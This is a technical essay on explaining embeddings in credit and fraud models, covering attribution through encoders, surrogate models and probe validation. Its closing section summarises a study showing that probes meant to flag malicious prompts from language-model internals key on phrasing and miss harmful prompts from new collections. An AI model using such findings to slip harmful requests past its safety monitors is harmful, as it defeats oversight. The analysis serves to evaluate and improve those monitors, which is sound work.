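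The difference matters because adding up separate values can make the total depend on the choice of coordinates again. Suppose the head computes z1·z2·c, where c is an ordinary column, and the baseline is zero. As with the three multiplied inputs in the previous section, the two coordinates get two thirds of the output if treated separately and half if grouped. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees leaves every score unchanged, but the separate values then add up to half.

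Grouping also saves computation, as it does for raw inputs. TreeSHAP already avoids most of that computation for tree models, so the main benefit of grouping there is a more stable explanation.

Treating the embedding as one group shows the analyst how much it mattered for this applicant but not why. Large effects can also cancel inside the group. If overdrafts raised the score by 2 through the embedding and a regular salary lowered it by 2, the group's contribution would be zero. If "transaction embedding" is the main reason given for most refusals, the explanation is clearly failing, because it hardly distinguishes one applicant from another.

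Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by type or by how strongly they depend on each other. For a lender, both approaches favour grouping the embedding with the columns that summarise transactions and keeping credit bureau data separate. A label such as "your transaction history" is still vague, but this grouping avoids dividing the same information arbitrarily between two entries.

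### Passing attributions back through the encoder

To find out which inputs were responsible, the analyst can attribute the score to the coordinates and then attribute each coordinate to the encoder's inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, developed a version of this for chains that mix neural networks, trees and linear models. They call it DeepSHAP. For a single baseline, input i gets

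φᵢ = Σⱼ ψⱼ · aᵢⱼ / Δzⱼ

Here ψⱼ is the head's attribution to coordinate j, Δzⱼ is how far that coordinate is from its baseline value, and aᵢⱼ is the part of Δzⱼ attributed to input i. So each input's share of ψⱼ equals its share of Δzⱼ. With many baselines, the analyst averages the results.

For the applicant, z1 contributes 3.0 to the score. Overdrafts account for 1.2 of its movement of 1.5 and salary regularity for 0.3, so they receive 2.4 and 0.6 of that contribution. The other coordinate contributes 0.5. Overdrafts moved it by 0.9 and salary regularity by −0.4, for a total movement of 0.5, so they receive 0.9 and −0.4. In total, overdrafts receive 3.3 and salary regularity 0.2, which is about 6% of the score of 3.5. In the previous section's summaries, salary regularity's share of the embedding ranged from 4% to 84%, but those figures were calculated without the head.

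Now suppose the lender also gives the head the overdraft count as an ordinary column with a weight of 1. The applicant's score rises to 5.0. The table shows how the explanation changes when the embedding is traced:

| Explanation | Attributions |
|---|---|
| Standard report on the head | z1: 3.0; z2: 0.5; overdraft column: 1.5 |
| Embedding treated as one feature | Embedding: 3.5; overdraft column: 1.5 |
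| Embedding traced to its inputs | Overdrafts: 4.8; salary regularity: 0.2 |

The report on the head attributes 30% of the score to the overdraft column, but overdrafts account for 96% of it once their influence through the embedding is included. The report can also give the wrong sign for a column's effect. If the overdraft column's weight were −1, the report would show overdrafts lowering the risk score by 1.5, although they would raise it by 1.8 overall. Weights like this can easily arise when a column overlaps with an embedding, because the head may use the column to correct the embedding's contribution.

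Chen and colleagues show the same problem in a simulated bank. They divided the features of HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit lines, among three models. One produced a fraud score, another a credit score, and the third, the bank's model, combined both scores with its own features. A report on the bank's model ranked the two scores as extremely important. Passing the attributions back through the two score models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, and the credit score on the time since the most recent delinquency.

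With a linear attribution method such as integrated gradients, the analyst can attribute one weighted sum of the coordinates for each baseline instead of attributing every coordinate separately, which takes much less computation. The weights are the ratios ψⱼ/Δzⱼ, so for the applicant the sum is 2z1 + z2. The method also lets a lender use an encoder that belongs to another company. The lender sends the coordinates' attributions to the encoder's owner, who passes them back to the inputs. Neither company has to reveal its model, but they do have to agree on the baselines.

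But dividing by Δzⱼ can produce misleadingly large attributions when the head is a tree. Suppose a coordinate differs from its baseline by only 0.01, a tree splits between the two values, and the split changes the score by 0.5. If one input raised the coordinate by 1.01 and another lowered it by 1.00, their attributions are 50.5 and −50. These still add up to 0.5, so checking the total won't reveal the problem. An analyst can instead look for huge contributions with opposite signs, and for results that change greatly after drawing new baselines.

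Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to satisfy all the axioms that justify Shapley values. In particular, two pipelines that give every applicant the same score may get different attributions because they divide the computation differently between encoder and head. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest it may be better to use a method that does satisfy the axioms, or an interpretable model, where either is feasible.

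### Explaining the whole pipeline as one function

The analyst can avoid this dependence on the pipeline's internal structure by ignoring the embedding and treating the encoder, the head and the code that computes the ordinary columns as one function from raw data to score. In the lending example with the extra column, this function is 3.2x1 − 0.4x2, so overdrafts receive an attribution of 4.8 and salary regularity receives 0.2.

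In a real pipeline, a change to the raw data has to reach everything computed from it. If the analyst deletes an overdraft from the history given to the encoder but leaves the overdraft column unchanged, the head receives a contradictory record. In the example, setting overdrafts to the average in the encoder alone would lower the score by 3.3 and miss the remaining 1.5. Tracing requires similar care, because the analyst has to recognise that the column and the encoder's input describe the same events before adding their contributions.

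The main drawback is having to run the encoder many times. Nubank's daily job scores more than 100 million customers and takes about five hours on 60 A100 processors. Explaining the scores of 100,000 applicants, with 1,000 altered histories each, would take about as many encoder runs as that job. The analyst also needs access to every model in the pipeline, which may be impossible if the encoder belongs to a vendor.

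A neural head reduces the computation needed to explain the score because integrated gradients can run from the score straight through to the encoder's inputs. Boosted trees have no gradients to pass back, which is also why Nubank replaced them when it wanted to train the encoder and head together. The jointly trained model raised ROC-AUC by 1.25% relative to boosted trees on the ordinary columns alone, compared with 0.97% for boosted trees that used separately fine-tuned embeddings. Using a head that is easier to explain therefore didn't lower Nubank's ROC-AUC, although its engineers had to work on the neural network for a while before it matched the trees.

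Chen and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate Shapley values by sampling inputs to the whole pipeline. In the simulated bank, they removed the five features with the largest positive or negative attributions and measured how the prediction changed. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best sampling methods and was several orders of magnitude faster. This result is encouraging for tracing, but the test had only 22 features and its "embedding" consisted of two scores. In a second test, a neural network extracted features from images of handwritten digits and boosted trees classified them. DeepSHAP matched IME and beat KernelSHAP, even though each sampling method used 100,000 samples.

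An attribution for the whole pipeline doesn't show whether overdrafts acted through the embedding or the column. That distinction matters to an engineer looking for a fault in the encoder, but not to an applicant. As before, a ranking that changes between runs is a sign of failure.

### Fitting a simpler model to the scores

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, fitted to predict the pipeline's scores from known features. Training one takes little compute and requires only the scores and the features, so a lender can do it without access to the encoder. Because the surrogate uses known features, its explanations are in familiar terms from the start.

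A surrogate can predict the scores well using a feature that doesn't affect them. For the original score, 2.2x1 − 0.4x2, an analyst might lack the overdraft count but have the number of late bills, which has a correlation of 0.95 with overdrafts and is independent of salary regularity. The best linear surrogate would then give late bills a weight of 2.09 and explain 91% of the variance in the scores. But the pipeline doesn't use late bills, so paying bills on time without changing anything else would leave the applicant's score the same.

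A poor fit is a sign of failure, but failure is possible even with a good fit, so the analyst should also change the raw data behind the surrogate's leading features and rerun the pipeline, if possible. Fit is averaged across applicants, so it is a weak guide to how closely the surrogate matches any one applicant's score. The surrogate's typical error in this example is 0.69, so it makes sense to report the gap between the surrogate's score and the original score alongside the explanation.

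Local surrogates imitate the pipeline only near one record. LIME, the best-known local method, fits a simple model to the pipeline's outputs for altered copies of the record. Chen and colleagues found that LIME performed much worse than DeepSHAP in the simulated bank and took about ten times as long.

The surrogate has to be trained on the pipeline's scores. A simple model trained on actual defaults is a separate predictor, and it may be accurate for different reasons than the pipeline. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) compares three models trained separately on the same credit data. The applicant's FICO credit score was the most important feature in logistic regression and boosted trees, while the loan amount was the most important in an explainable boosting machine, a more interpretable relative of boosted trees. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring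 importance differently in each model. Still, it would be risky to explain one model's refusal to an applicant using reasons taken from another.

### TRACK, a model with exact contributions from each transaction

Developers can build an encoder whose score divides exactly among the transactions, instead of explaining an arbitrary encoder afterwards. *TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2027) does this to detect money laundering. Its training labels indicate only whether an account had at least one flagged transaction in a given period, not which transactions were flagged.

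The model encodes each transaction separately with the same small neural network. Max-pooling then sets each coordinate of the account's embedding to the largest value of that coordinate among the account's transactions. A linear head turns the embedding into a score, in log-odds. Each coordinate contributes its value times its weight, and this whole contribution can be assigned to the one transaction that supplied the value. A transaction's total is the sum of the contributions from the coordinates it supplied, and the totals for all transactions add up to the score minus the head's constant term.

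The head can also score a transaction on its own, as if it were the only one in the account. Here is a small example with two coordinates, both with weight 1, and a constant of zero:

| Transaction | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Own score | Contribution to the account's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0 |

The account's embedding is (3.0, 1.0), so its score is 4.0. Transaction A contributes the most but looks the least suspicious on its own. Transaction C contributes nothing because another transaction has a slightly higher value on each coordinate, but an investigator would probably want to see it.

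Lim and colleagues keep the two quantities separate for this reason. The contributions explain how the model arrived at the account's score, but at most one transaction per coordinate can have a nonzero contribution, so they can't rank a long history. The transactions' own scores can rank all of them, but don't add up to the account's score. (If the model averaged the encoded transactions instead, each contribution would just be the transaction's own score divided by the number of transactions, ignoring the constant. But averaging did worse on all five of their datasets, and average precision on a real network of transfers between banks fell from 0.672 to 0.443.)

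On that network, among accounts with at least one flagged transaction, the transaction with the highest own score was flagged in 84% of cases, compared with 46% for a random choice. The random figure is high because the median account had only two transactions in the period. In AMLSim, a simulated dataset with a median of 216 transactions per account, the figures were 99.5% and 4%. These results show that the ranking is useful to investigators, but they don't test the contributions, which are exact by construction.

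Exact contributions still don't show what would happen if a transaction were missing. Deleting A from the example would lower the account's score by only 0.1, because B and C have nearly the same value on the first coordinate. Each transaction also enters the encoder with up to 44 features describing the earlier behaviour of its two accounts, such as how unusual the amount is, so part of its contribution may come from earlier events. Finding out whether the amount or the timing mattered requires a further attribution through the small neural network.

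Lim and colleagues report that TRACK had higher average precision on all five datasets than the tabular and graph models they trained on account labels. A variant that judged each account only by its highest-scoring transaction did slightly better than TRACK on three of the datasets but much worse on the other two. TRACK's design wouldn't carry over to an encoder like PRAGMA, because PRAGMA's transformer mixes information between events before producing the embedding.

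### What embeddings add to familiar features

This work is easier to justify if the embedding improves the score. *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection* (Butvinik, Marcus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does at the software company NICE Actimize, using real business payments. Boosted trees were trained to detect fraud from 30 features designed by experts, from a 32-number embedding, and from both together. ROC-AUC was 0.9245 with the expert features alone, 0.9205 with both, and 0.8644 with the embedding alone.

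Butvinik and colleagues conclude that the embedding largely overlaps with the expert features. That is plausible, but overfitting could also have hidden a small benefit, because the model with both inputs fitted its training data more closely (0.992 against 0.977) without doing better on new data. The drop of 0.004 comes from a single split of the data, so it isn't good evidence that the embedding makes the model worse.

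After a result like this, the simplest way to make the score explainable is to leave the embedding out and explain the score with the 30 named features. If the company kept the embedding alongside them, the trees could split the credit for the same behaviour between a named feature and several unnamed coordinates, as in the overdraft example. The company also couldn't use the simpler model's explanations for the combined model's scores. The two models have similar overall accuracy, but the combined one caught slightly more fraud at false-positive rates of about 3–6% and slightly less at higher rates, so they rank some customers differently.

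Nubank responded to overlap in the opposite way. Braithwaite and colleagues report that they could remove 90% of the hand-crafted transaction features that the embedding had made redundant, with no loss in performance. Removing them saves engineering work but makes the score harder to explain, because influence moves from named columns to unnamed coordinates. The remaining columns still matter. In a smaller test, ROC-AUC was 2.83% lower with transactions alone than with the jointly trained model, and 0.96% lower with the ordinary columns alone.

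In *Learned Sequence Representations over Raw Credit Events for Credit-Abuse Scoring*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from replacing engineered summaries of credit events with a representation learned from the events themselves. On data from a later period than the training data, PR-AUC rose from 0.068 to 0.147 with boosted trees, and from 0.097 to 0.141 with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables. Both kinds of head improved, so the summaries had probably lost information that changing the head could not easily recover. However, they fine-tuned the encoder on abuse labels, which gave it an advantage over summaries that were not fitted to the task.

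In a case like this, an explanation limited to the old summaries would leave out much of what helps the model identify abuse. A surrogate built from them would probably fit poorly, or attribute the effect of the missing information to the summaries most strongly correlated with it. A familiar feature that nobody had computed, such as several credit applications within a week, might capture some of that information, so the result doesn't prove that it can't be described.

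## Training a probe and checking what its accuracy shows

An analyst can check whether an embedding contains a known feature, such as whether a customer is a student, by training a probe on some customers and testing it on others. Interpreting the result takes longer than the few minutes needed to train the probe, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the encoder learned.

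### Training the probe

The analyst first freezes the encoder and computes an embedding for each record. If training the probe also changed the encoder, the probe's accuracy would show what the encoder could learn to represent, not what it already represents.

The next step is to choose known features and label each customer with them. The analyst can compute some, such as the number of overdrafts in the past year, from the raw data. Others, such as the occupation on a loan application, come from outside records. The label should describe the customer on the date the history ends, because a label from six months later would turn the probe into a forecast. Fixing the list of features in advance also helps, because if the analyst tries 200 features that the embedding doesn't contain, about ten will pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance.

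The analyst then splits the data by customer and by date. If each customer has one embedding per month, as in Burakov's EventGPT, a random split could put a customer's March embedding in the training set and her April embedding in the test set. The probe could then score well just by recognising her. It is safer to train on some customers' embeddings from January to June and test on other customers' embeddings from July to December.

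For a yes/no feature, the usual probe is a logistic regression, which gives the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−Σ log(probability given to the correct label) + λ‖w‖²

The second term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. The analyst sets its strength λ using customers outside the training and test sets. Without regularisation, a linear probe on 192 coordinates can fit almost any labels for up to 193 customers, so a perfect fit to the training data may mean nothing. Analysts standardise the coordinates first because those on a small scale need larger weights and would be penalised more. For a numerical feature, they use linear regression with the same penalty. In the lending example, a lightly regularised probe for salary regularity recovers the formula −0.6z1 + 0.8z2 almost exactly.

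### Choosing a measure for a rare feature

Suppose 5% of the lender's customers are students. A probe could then reach 95% accuracy by labeling everyone a non-student, without using the embedding.

Accuracy can also hide a real signal. Suppose students' salaries are on average 1.5 standard deviations less regular than other customers', with the same spread in both groups, and overdrafts are unrelated to being a student. The best linear probe then has a ROC-AUC of 0.86 but an accuracy of only 95.2%, because very few customers have salaries so irregular that they are more likely than not to be students.

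The analyst could lower the threshold until the probe flags half the students. Among 10,000 customers, it would then flag 250 students and about 635 others. Accuracy would fall to 91.2%, yet 28% of the flagged customers would be students, more than five times the overall rate.

For rare features, ROC-AUC or PR-AUC is a better metric to report than accuracy. A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the feature's base rate, so 0.2 is good for a feature that 1% of customers have but worse than random for one that half of them have. The test set should keep the true base rate, because adding extra customers who have the feature would raise the PR-AUC without improving the probe.

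The uncertainty in a probe's recall depends mainly on the number of customers who have the feature. If a probe correctly identifies half of 500 students, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 percentage points, compared with about ±14 points for 50 students. If each customer has several embeddings, the analyst should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole customers, because one person's monthly records are not independent.

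Retraining the encoder adds further variation. *CARTA* reports a mean PR-AUC of 0.217 for linear fraud prediction over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.034. In a single run, one way of hiding inputs during training had looked better than another, but the advantage disappeared over five runs. This variation matters for claims about a training method, but not for a lender explaining the one encoder it has in production.

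### Explaining an embedding versus testing its usefulness

Other researchers besides Revolut's also use the word "probe" for a scoring head. In *Open Banking Foundational Model*, Polleti, Santana and Fontes (2025) fitted both scoring heads and probes. Their encoder, built at the payments company Trustly, reads bank transactions as text and was pretrained on 10 million North American accounts. They then fitted a logistic regression for each of 19 tasks, using 385,012 accounts from a later period.

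Six of the tasks are to predict failed or disputed payments in the following month. Success on these shows that the embedding is useful for managing risk, but not what it represents. The other 13 tasks are to predict features of the account or its holder, such as age group, income, state, bank and account type. These features are known, so they can help explain the embedding.

Polleti and colleagues compared two versions of their encoder with CoLES, an older method for embedding sequences of events, and with hand-made summaries such as total and average amounts. They published only rescaled scores, in which the worst of the four methods gets 0 on each task and the best gets 1:

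| Task | BERT version | DistilBERT version | CoLES | Hand-made features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Bank | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Income | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Average balance | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Insufficient funds next month | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Unauthorised payment next month | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These scores rank the methods but don't show whether a feature is decodable at all. Rescaling would turn ROC-AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52 into 0 and 1, and would do the same to 0.55 and 0.95.

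The encoder may have done poorly on income and balance because it usually reads fewer than 20 transactions per account and sorts their amounts into buckets, while the hand-made totals cover the whole history. Polleti and colleagues suggest instead that the encoder struggles when a feature has many categories. That is less likely, because income and balance have 50 categories each, but so do the bank and the city, which the encoder identified best. The hand-made features are also limited, because they apparently leave out the free-text descriptions, which may name a bank or a place.

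The gender labels come from account holders' first names. The data was anonymised, but an analyst using labels like these should check that no names remain in the descriptions of transfers. If names do remain, the probe could predict gender from them rather than from spending.

### Comparing with the raw inputs

A probe's score is hard to interpret without another score to compare it with. The most obvious comparison is with the same kind of probe trained on the encoder's raw inputs, which shows whether the encoder has made the feature easier to predict. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, also describes comparing the probe with an upper bound, such as a more powerful model trained to predict the feature directly from the inputs.

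The experiments in CARTA include both kinds of comparison. The fitted models are scoring heads for fraud, but the same reasoning applies to probes. One dataset, IEEE-CIS, has 590,540 card transactions, of which 3.5% are fraudulent. The other, TabFormer, is synthetic, and the experiments used 2 million of its transactions, of which 0.13% are fraudulent. The table gives PR-AUC:

| Input | IEEE-CIS, linear | IEEE-CIS, boosted trees | TabFormer, linear | TabFormer, boosted trees |
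|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Raw inputs | 0.134 | 0.616 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Raw inputs compressed to 16 numbers by a linear method | 0.112 | 0.455 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| CARTA embedding (16 numbers) | 0.217 | 0.465 | 0.008 | 0.508 |

On IEEE-CIS, the linear model did better with the embedding than with the raw inputs, but boosted trees did much better with the raw inputs. The encoder made fraud easier for a linear model to detect but lost or obscured some information that trees could use. For trees, the embedding was hardly better than linear compression.

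A comparison with raw inputs should give both models the same information, but the TabFormer comparison did not. The encoder received the merchant's name, city and postcode, while the raw inputs left them out because giving each possible value its own column would have taken too much memory. When the researchers replaced each value in these fields with its frequency, boosted trees reached 0.411. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that handles such fields directly, reached 0.711.

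TabFormer also shows how much a linear probe can miss. The linear model recovered almost nothing from the embedding, while trees reached 0.508. In a separate experiment, removing a schedule that repeatedly relaxed one of the training penalties raised the linear model's PR-AUC from 0.014 to 0.219, but the trees' only from 0.401 to 0.431. Each setting had only one encoder, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, a poor linear result is weak evidence that the embedding lacks the information.

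### Comparing with an untrained encoder

A probe can decode a feature even if training did nothing to put it in the embedding. In the lending example, suppose the encoder's four weights were random. The transformation would almost certainly be invertible, so a linear probe could still recover overdrafts and salary regularity perfectly. Its success would show that the encoder had preserved the information in the inputs, but not that it had learned anything about them.

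As with attributions, the remedy is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the encoder with random weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019) did this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* with ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence. They trained linear probes to predict whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other classes. Accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. It was still 96.3% when the layers that process context were untrained, so training them added less than one percentage point.

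The gap can be much larger for other features. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) found that accuracy for word classes was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while accuracy for types of phrase was 86.4% and 77.6%. In both studies, the untrained models kept the trained vectors for individual words and randomised only the layers above them. With a transaction encoder, an analyst could randomise everything, or could keep the trained vectors for tokens such as merchant types to isolate what the encoder learned about combining events.

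### Comparing with shuffled and control labels

The analyst can also keep the embeddings and change the labels, most simply by shuffling the student labels among customers and retraining the probe. The retrained probe's ROC-AUC on new customers should be about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information has probably leaked between the training and test sets, for example because the same customer appears in both.

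Shuffling labels across all customers won't detect a probe that relies on a shortcut. Suppose 10% of customers live in university towns, where 32% are students, and only 2% are students elsewhere, so the overall rate is still 5%. A probe that detects only whether someone lives in a university town would have a ROC-AUC of 0.78, although it couldn't distinguish students from their neighbours.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how easily a probe can rely on this kind of grouping. For word classes, they gave every distinct word a random class and applied it wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its class. They define selectivity as

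selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

On ELMo's first layer, they found:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher on the real labels but was far better at memorising random ones. Stronger weight penalties and smaller training sets could also increase selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not consistently increase it.

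Selectivity can change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's second layer were only slightly more accurate than probes on the untrained version, but their selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on identifying individual words.

To build a control task for customers, the analyst chooses a grouping that the probe might recognise, such as town, employer or bank. The analyst then draws a random label for each group and gives it to every record in that group, following the steps that *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out for words. Some groups must appear in both the training and test sets, or memorised labels cannot help the probe on the test set. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to features of whole sentences, and embeddings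 of whole customer histories raise the same difficulty.

Shuffling the real labels within each town is a more direct test for the student example. This keeps the proportion of students in every town but breaks the link between labels and individuals. The probe that detects only university towns would still reach about 0.78, the same as with the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for language models, with positions in a chain of reasoning in place of towns. Shuffling labels within positions lowered ROC-AUC by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so those probes were detecting more than position.

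*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as evidence that a representation encodes the feature. That inference depends on the control, as the student example shows. If labels were shuffled among all customers, the university-town probe would fall from 0.78 to 0.5 and appear highly selective.

Low selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on control labels. This made it look the least selective of those tested, although other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. If an embedding makes each word easy to identify, it also makes any label attached to that word easier to learn, so control accuracy depends on the embedding as well as the probe.

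### Measuring how hard a feature is to extract

Two embeddings can give the same final accuracy even if one needs far more training data or a much more complicated probe. Voita and Titov measure this difference with description length. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the embeddings, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe that predicts them.

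Their online code conveys the probe indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a model. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on all the labels so far, and so on. With K possible labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂(probability given to the correct labels in each later block)

Suppose that half of 800 customers have a feature. Sending the labels without a model takes 800 bits. In the table below, probes on both embeddings end up giving the correct label a probability of 0.9, but embedding B needs 400 customers to get there:

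| Customers | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no model | 100 | no model | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.9 | 15 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.7 | 103 |
| 401–800 | 0.9 | 61 | 0.9 | 61 |
| Total | | 206 | | 364 |

For a rare feature, the comparison has to allow for the base rate. Someone who knows only that 5% of customers are students needs about 0.286 bits per label, or 229 bits to encode the labels of 800 customers. A description length of 250 bits would be poor, even though it is far below 800 bits.

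The alternative to the online code is a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Training treats each weight as uncertain and minimises the total bits for the weights and the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits. Both codes gave similar results in the experiments, and the online code is easier to use because it only requires retraining an ordinary probe on larger and larger samples.

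Description length was more reliable than accuracy at distinguishing real word classes from random control labels. On ELMo's vectors for individual words, before any processing of context, a neural probe scored 93.7% on the real classes and 96.3% on the random ones. Description length, measured with an online code, was 173,000 bits for the real classes and 302,000 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real classes in all ten. Description length also showed a larger difference between trained and untrained encoders. For word classes, the code for the untrained encoder was 53% longer, although accuracy was only 2.1 points lower.

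### Can an embedding contain more than its input?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection to probing. They treat it as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature T and an embedding Z,

I(T; Z) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand, and H(T | Z) is what remains once the embedding is known. The embedding is computed from the input X, and processing can't add information about T, so

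I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X)

Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption for language models that different inputs always have different embeddings. If the assumption holds, a sentence's embeddings contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. On this view, probing can't reveal anything that the encoder added.

They also reject the usual preference for simple probes, because the best probe gives the tightest lower bound on the mutual information between T and Z. A probe's average loss on new data, in bits, can't be lower than H(T | Z) except by sampling error, so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound. For student status, H(T) is 0.286 bits. A linear probe with a loss of 0.22 shows that the embedding contains at least about 0.07 bits of information about student status. If a larger network has a loss of 0.19, the bound rises to about 0.10, which means the linear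 probe understated the information in the embedding.

The mathematics is right, but mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to use. An encrypted transaction history contains as much information as the original, yet no ordinary scoring head could predict default from it. A probe can measure ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues say needs a more formal definition. Description length is one attempt at that definition. The CARTA results on IEEE-CIS are consistent with both points. The embedding can't have contained more information about fraud than the raw inputs, but a linear model could extract more of that information from the embedding.

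Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, express a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; Z) + (the probe's distance from the ideal predictor)

A low loss can reflect an informative embedding, a probe that has learned the task well, or both, and the loss alone can't show which. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend using a control. They also argue that selectivity, which uses randomised labels, is nearly equivalent to the control proposed by Pimentel and colleagues, which randomises the representation instead. The algebra supports this if both controls are completely random, but the experiments are less convincing. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and loss correlated about as weakly with each other.

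A lender should choose a probe based on the scoring head. If the head is linear, a linear probe shows which features the head could use directly. If the head is a set of boosted trees, it makes sense to try a tree-based probe as well and report both results. Checking whether the head actually uses a feature requires a different test.

### How many labelled customers a probe needs

The amount of data needed to train and test a probe depends on the claim. Showing that a common feature can be decoded from an embedding may take a few hundred customers, while showing that one encoder represents it slightly better than another may take tens of thousands.

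In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate how many training examples are needed to compare two probes. The analyst measures the difference in the probes' accuracy in a small pilot study, then uses a mathematical bound to calculate how many examples would keep the error from limited training data below half that difference. For a difference of 10 percentage points and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, they calculate about 40,000 examples.

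That calculation undercounts the probe's possible settings. A probe with 4,097 weights, each with 2³² possible values, has (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible settings, but the calculation uses 2³² × 4,097. With the correct number, the same bound requires about 73 million examples, so the procedure doesn't provide the guarantee it seems to. It may still work as a rule of thumb. In the comparisons that Zhu and colleagues tested, the recommended sample sizes always gave at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

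McNemar's test detects differences in accuracy between two probes by counting only the records on which exactly one probe is right. If probe A alone is right about 60 customers and probe B alone about 40, the test statistic is (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0, just above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. With 2,000 test customers, the difference in accuracy would be only one percentage point.

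A learning curve can also help show whether a probe has enough labels. In CARTA, a linear model on the IEEE-CIS embeddings reached a PR-AUC of 0.206 with 1% of the training labels (about 4,100 transactions, including about 145 frauds) and 0.217 with all of them, so more labels would probably not have helped. The raw inputs did better with 1% of the labels (0.162) than with 100% (0.134), so it is fairer to compare the embeddings' 0.206 with 0.162 than with 0.134, the comparison CARTA emphasises.

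### When the period or market changes

A probe can pass a test on new customers and still fail on data from somewhere else. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for help making a bomb, from the internal vectors of language models. They trained each probe on one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts. The table shows accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections, and on two new collections, for probes trained with one of the malicious collections:

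| Language model | Familiar collections | HarmBench (new) | AdvBench (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

The new collections contain only malicious prompts, so each figure is the share of prompts that the probe caught. Some probes trained on a different malicious collection caught almost none.

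Wang and colleagues compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple model that uses only counts of words and short phrases. Naive Bayes usually scored above 95% on data similar to its training data, so a probe's high score on such data doesn't show that it detected harmfulness. However, the success of naive Bayes doesn't prove that the probes relied on words.

Edited prompts provide more direct evidence that the probes relied heavily on phrasing. The researchers replaced harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the edited prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

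The language models themselves classified 96.5–100% of prompts correctly when asked directly, so they could recognise harmfulness even though the probes had not learned to detect it. Each probe was trained on only one malicious and one harmless collection, so the style of a collection predicted the label as well as harmfulness did. Training on many collections might have produced probes that detect something more general. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is inherent to probing therefore goes too far, although they found it with several kinds of classifier and at different layers.

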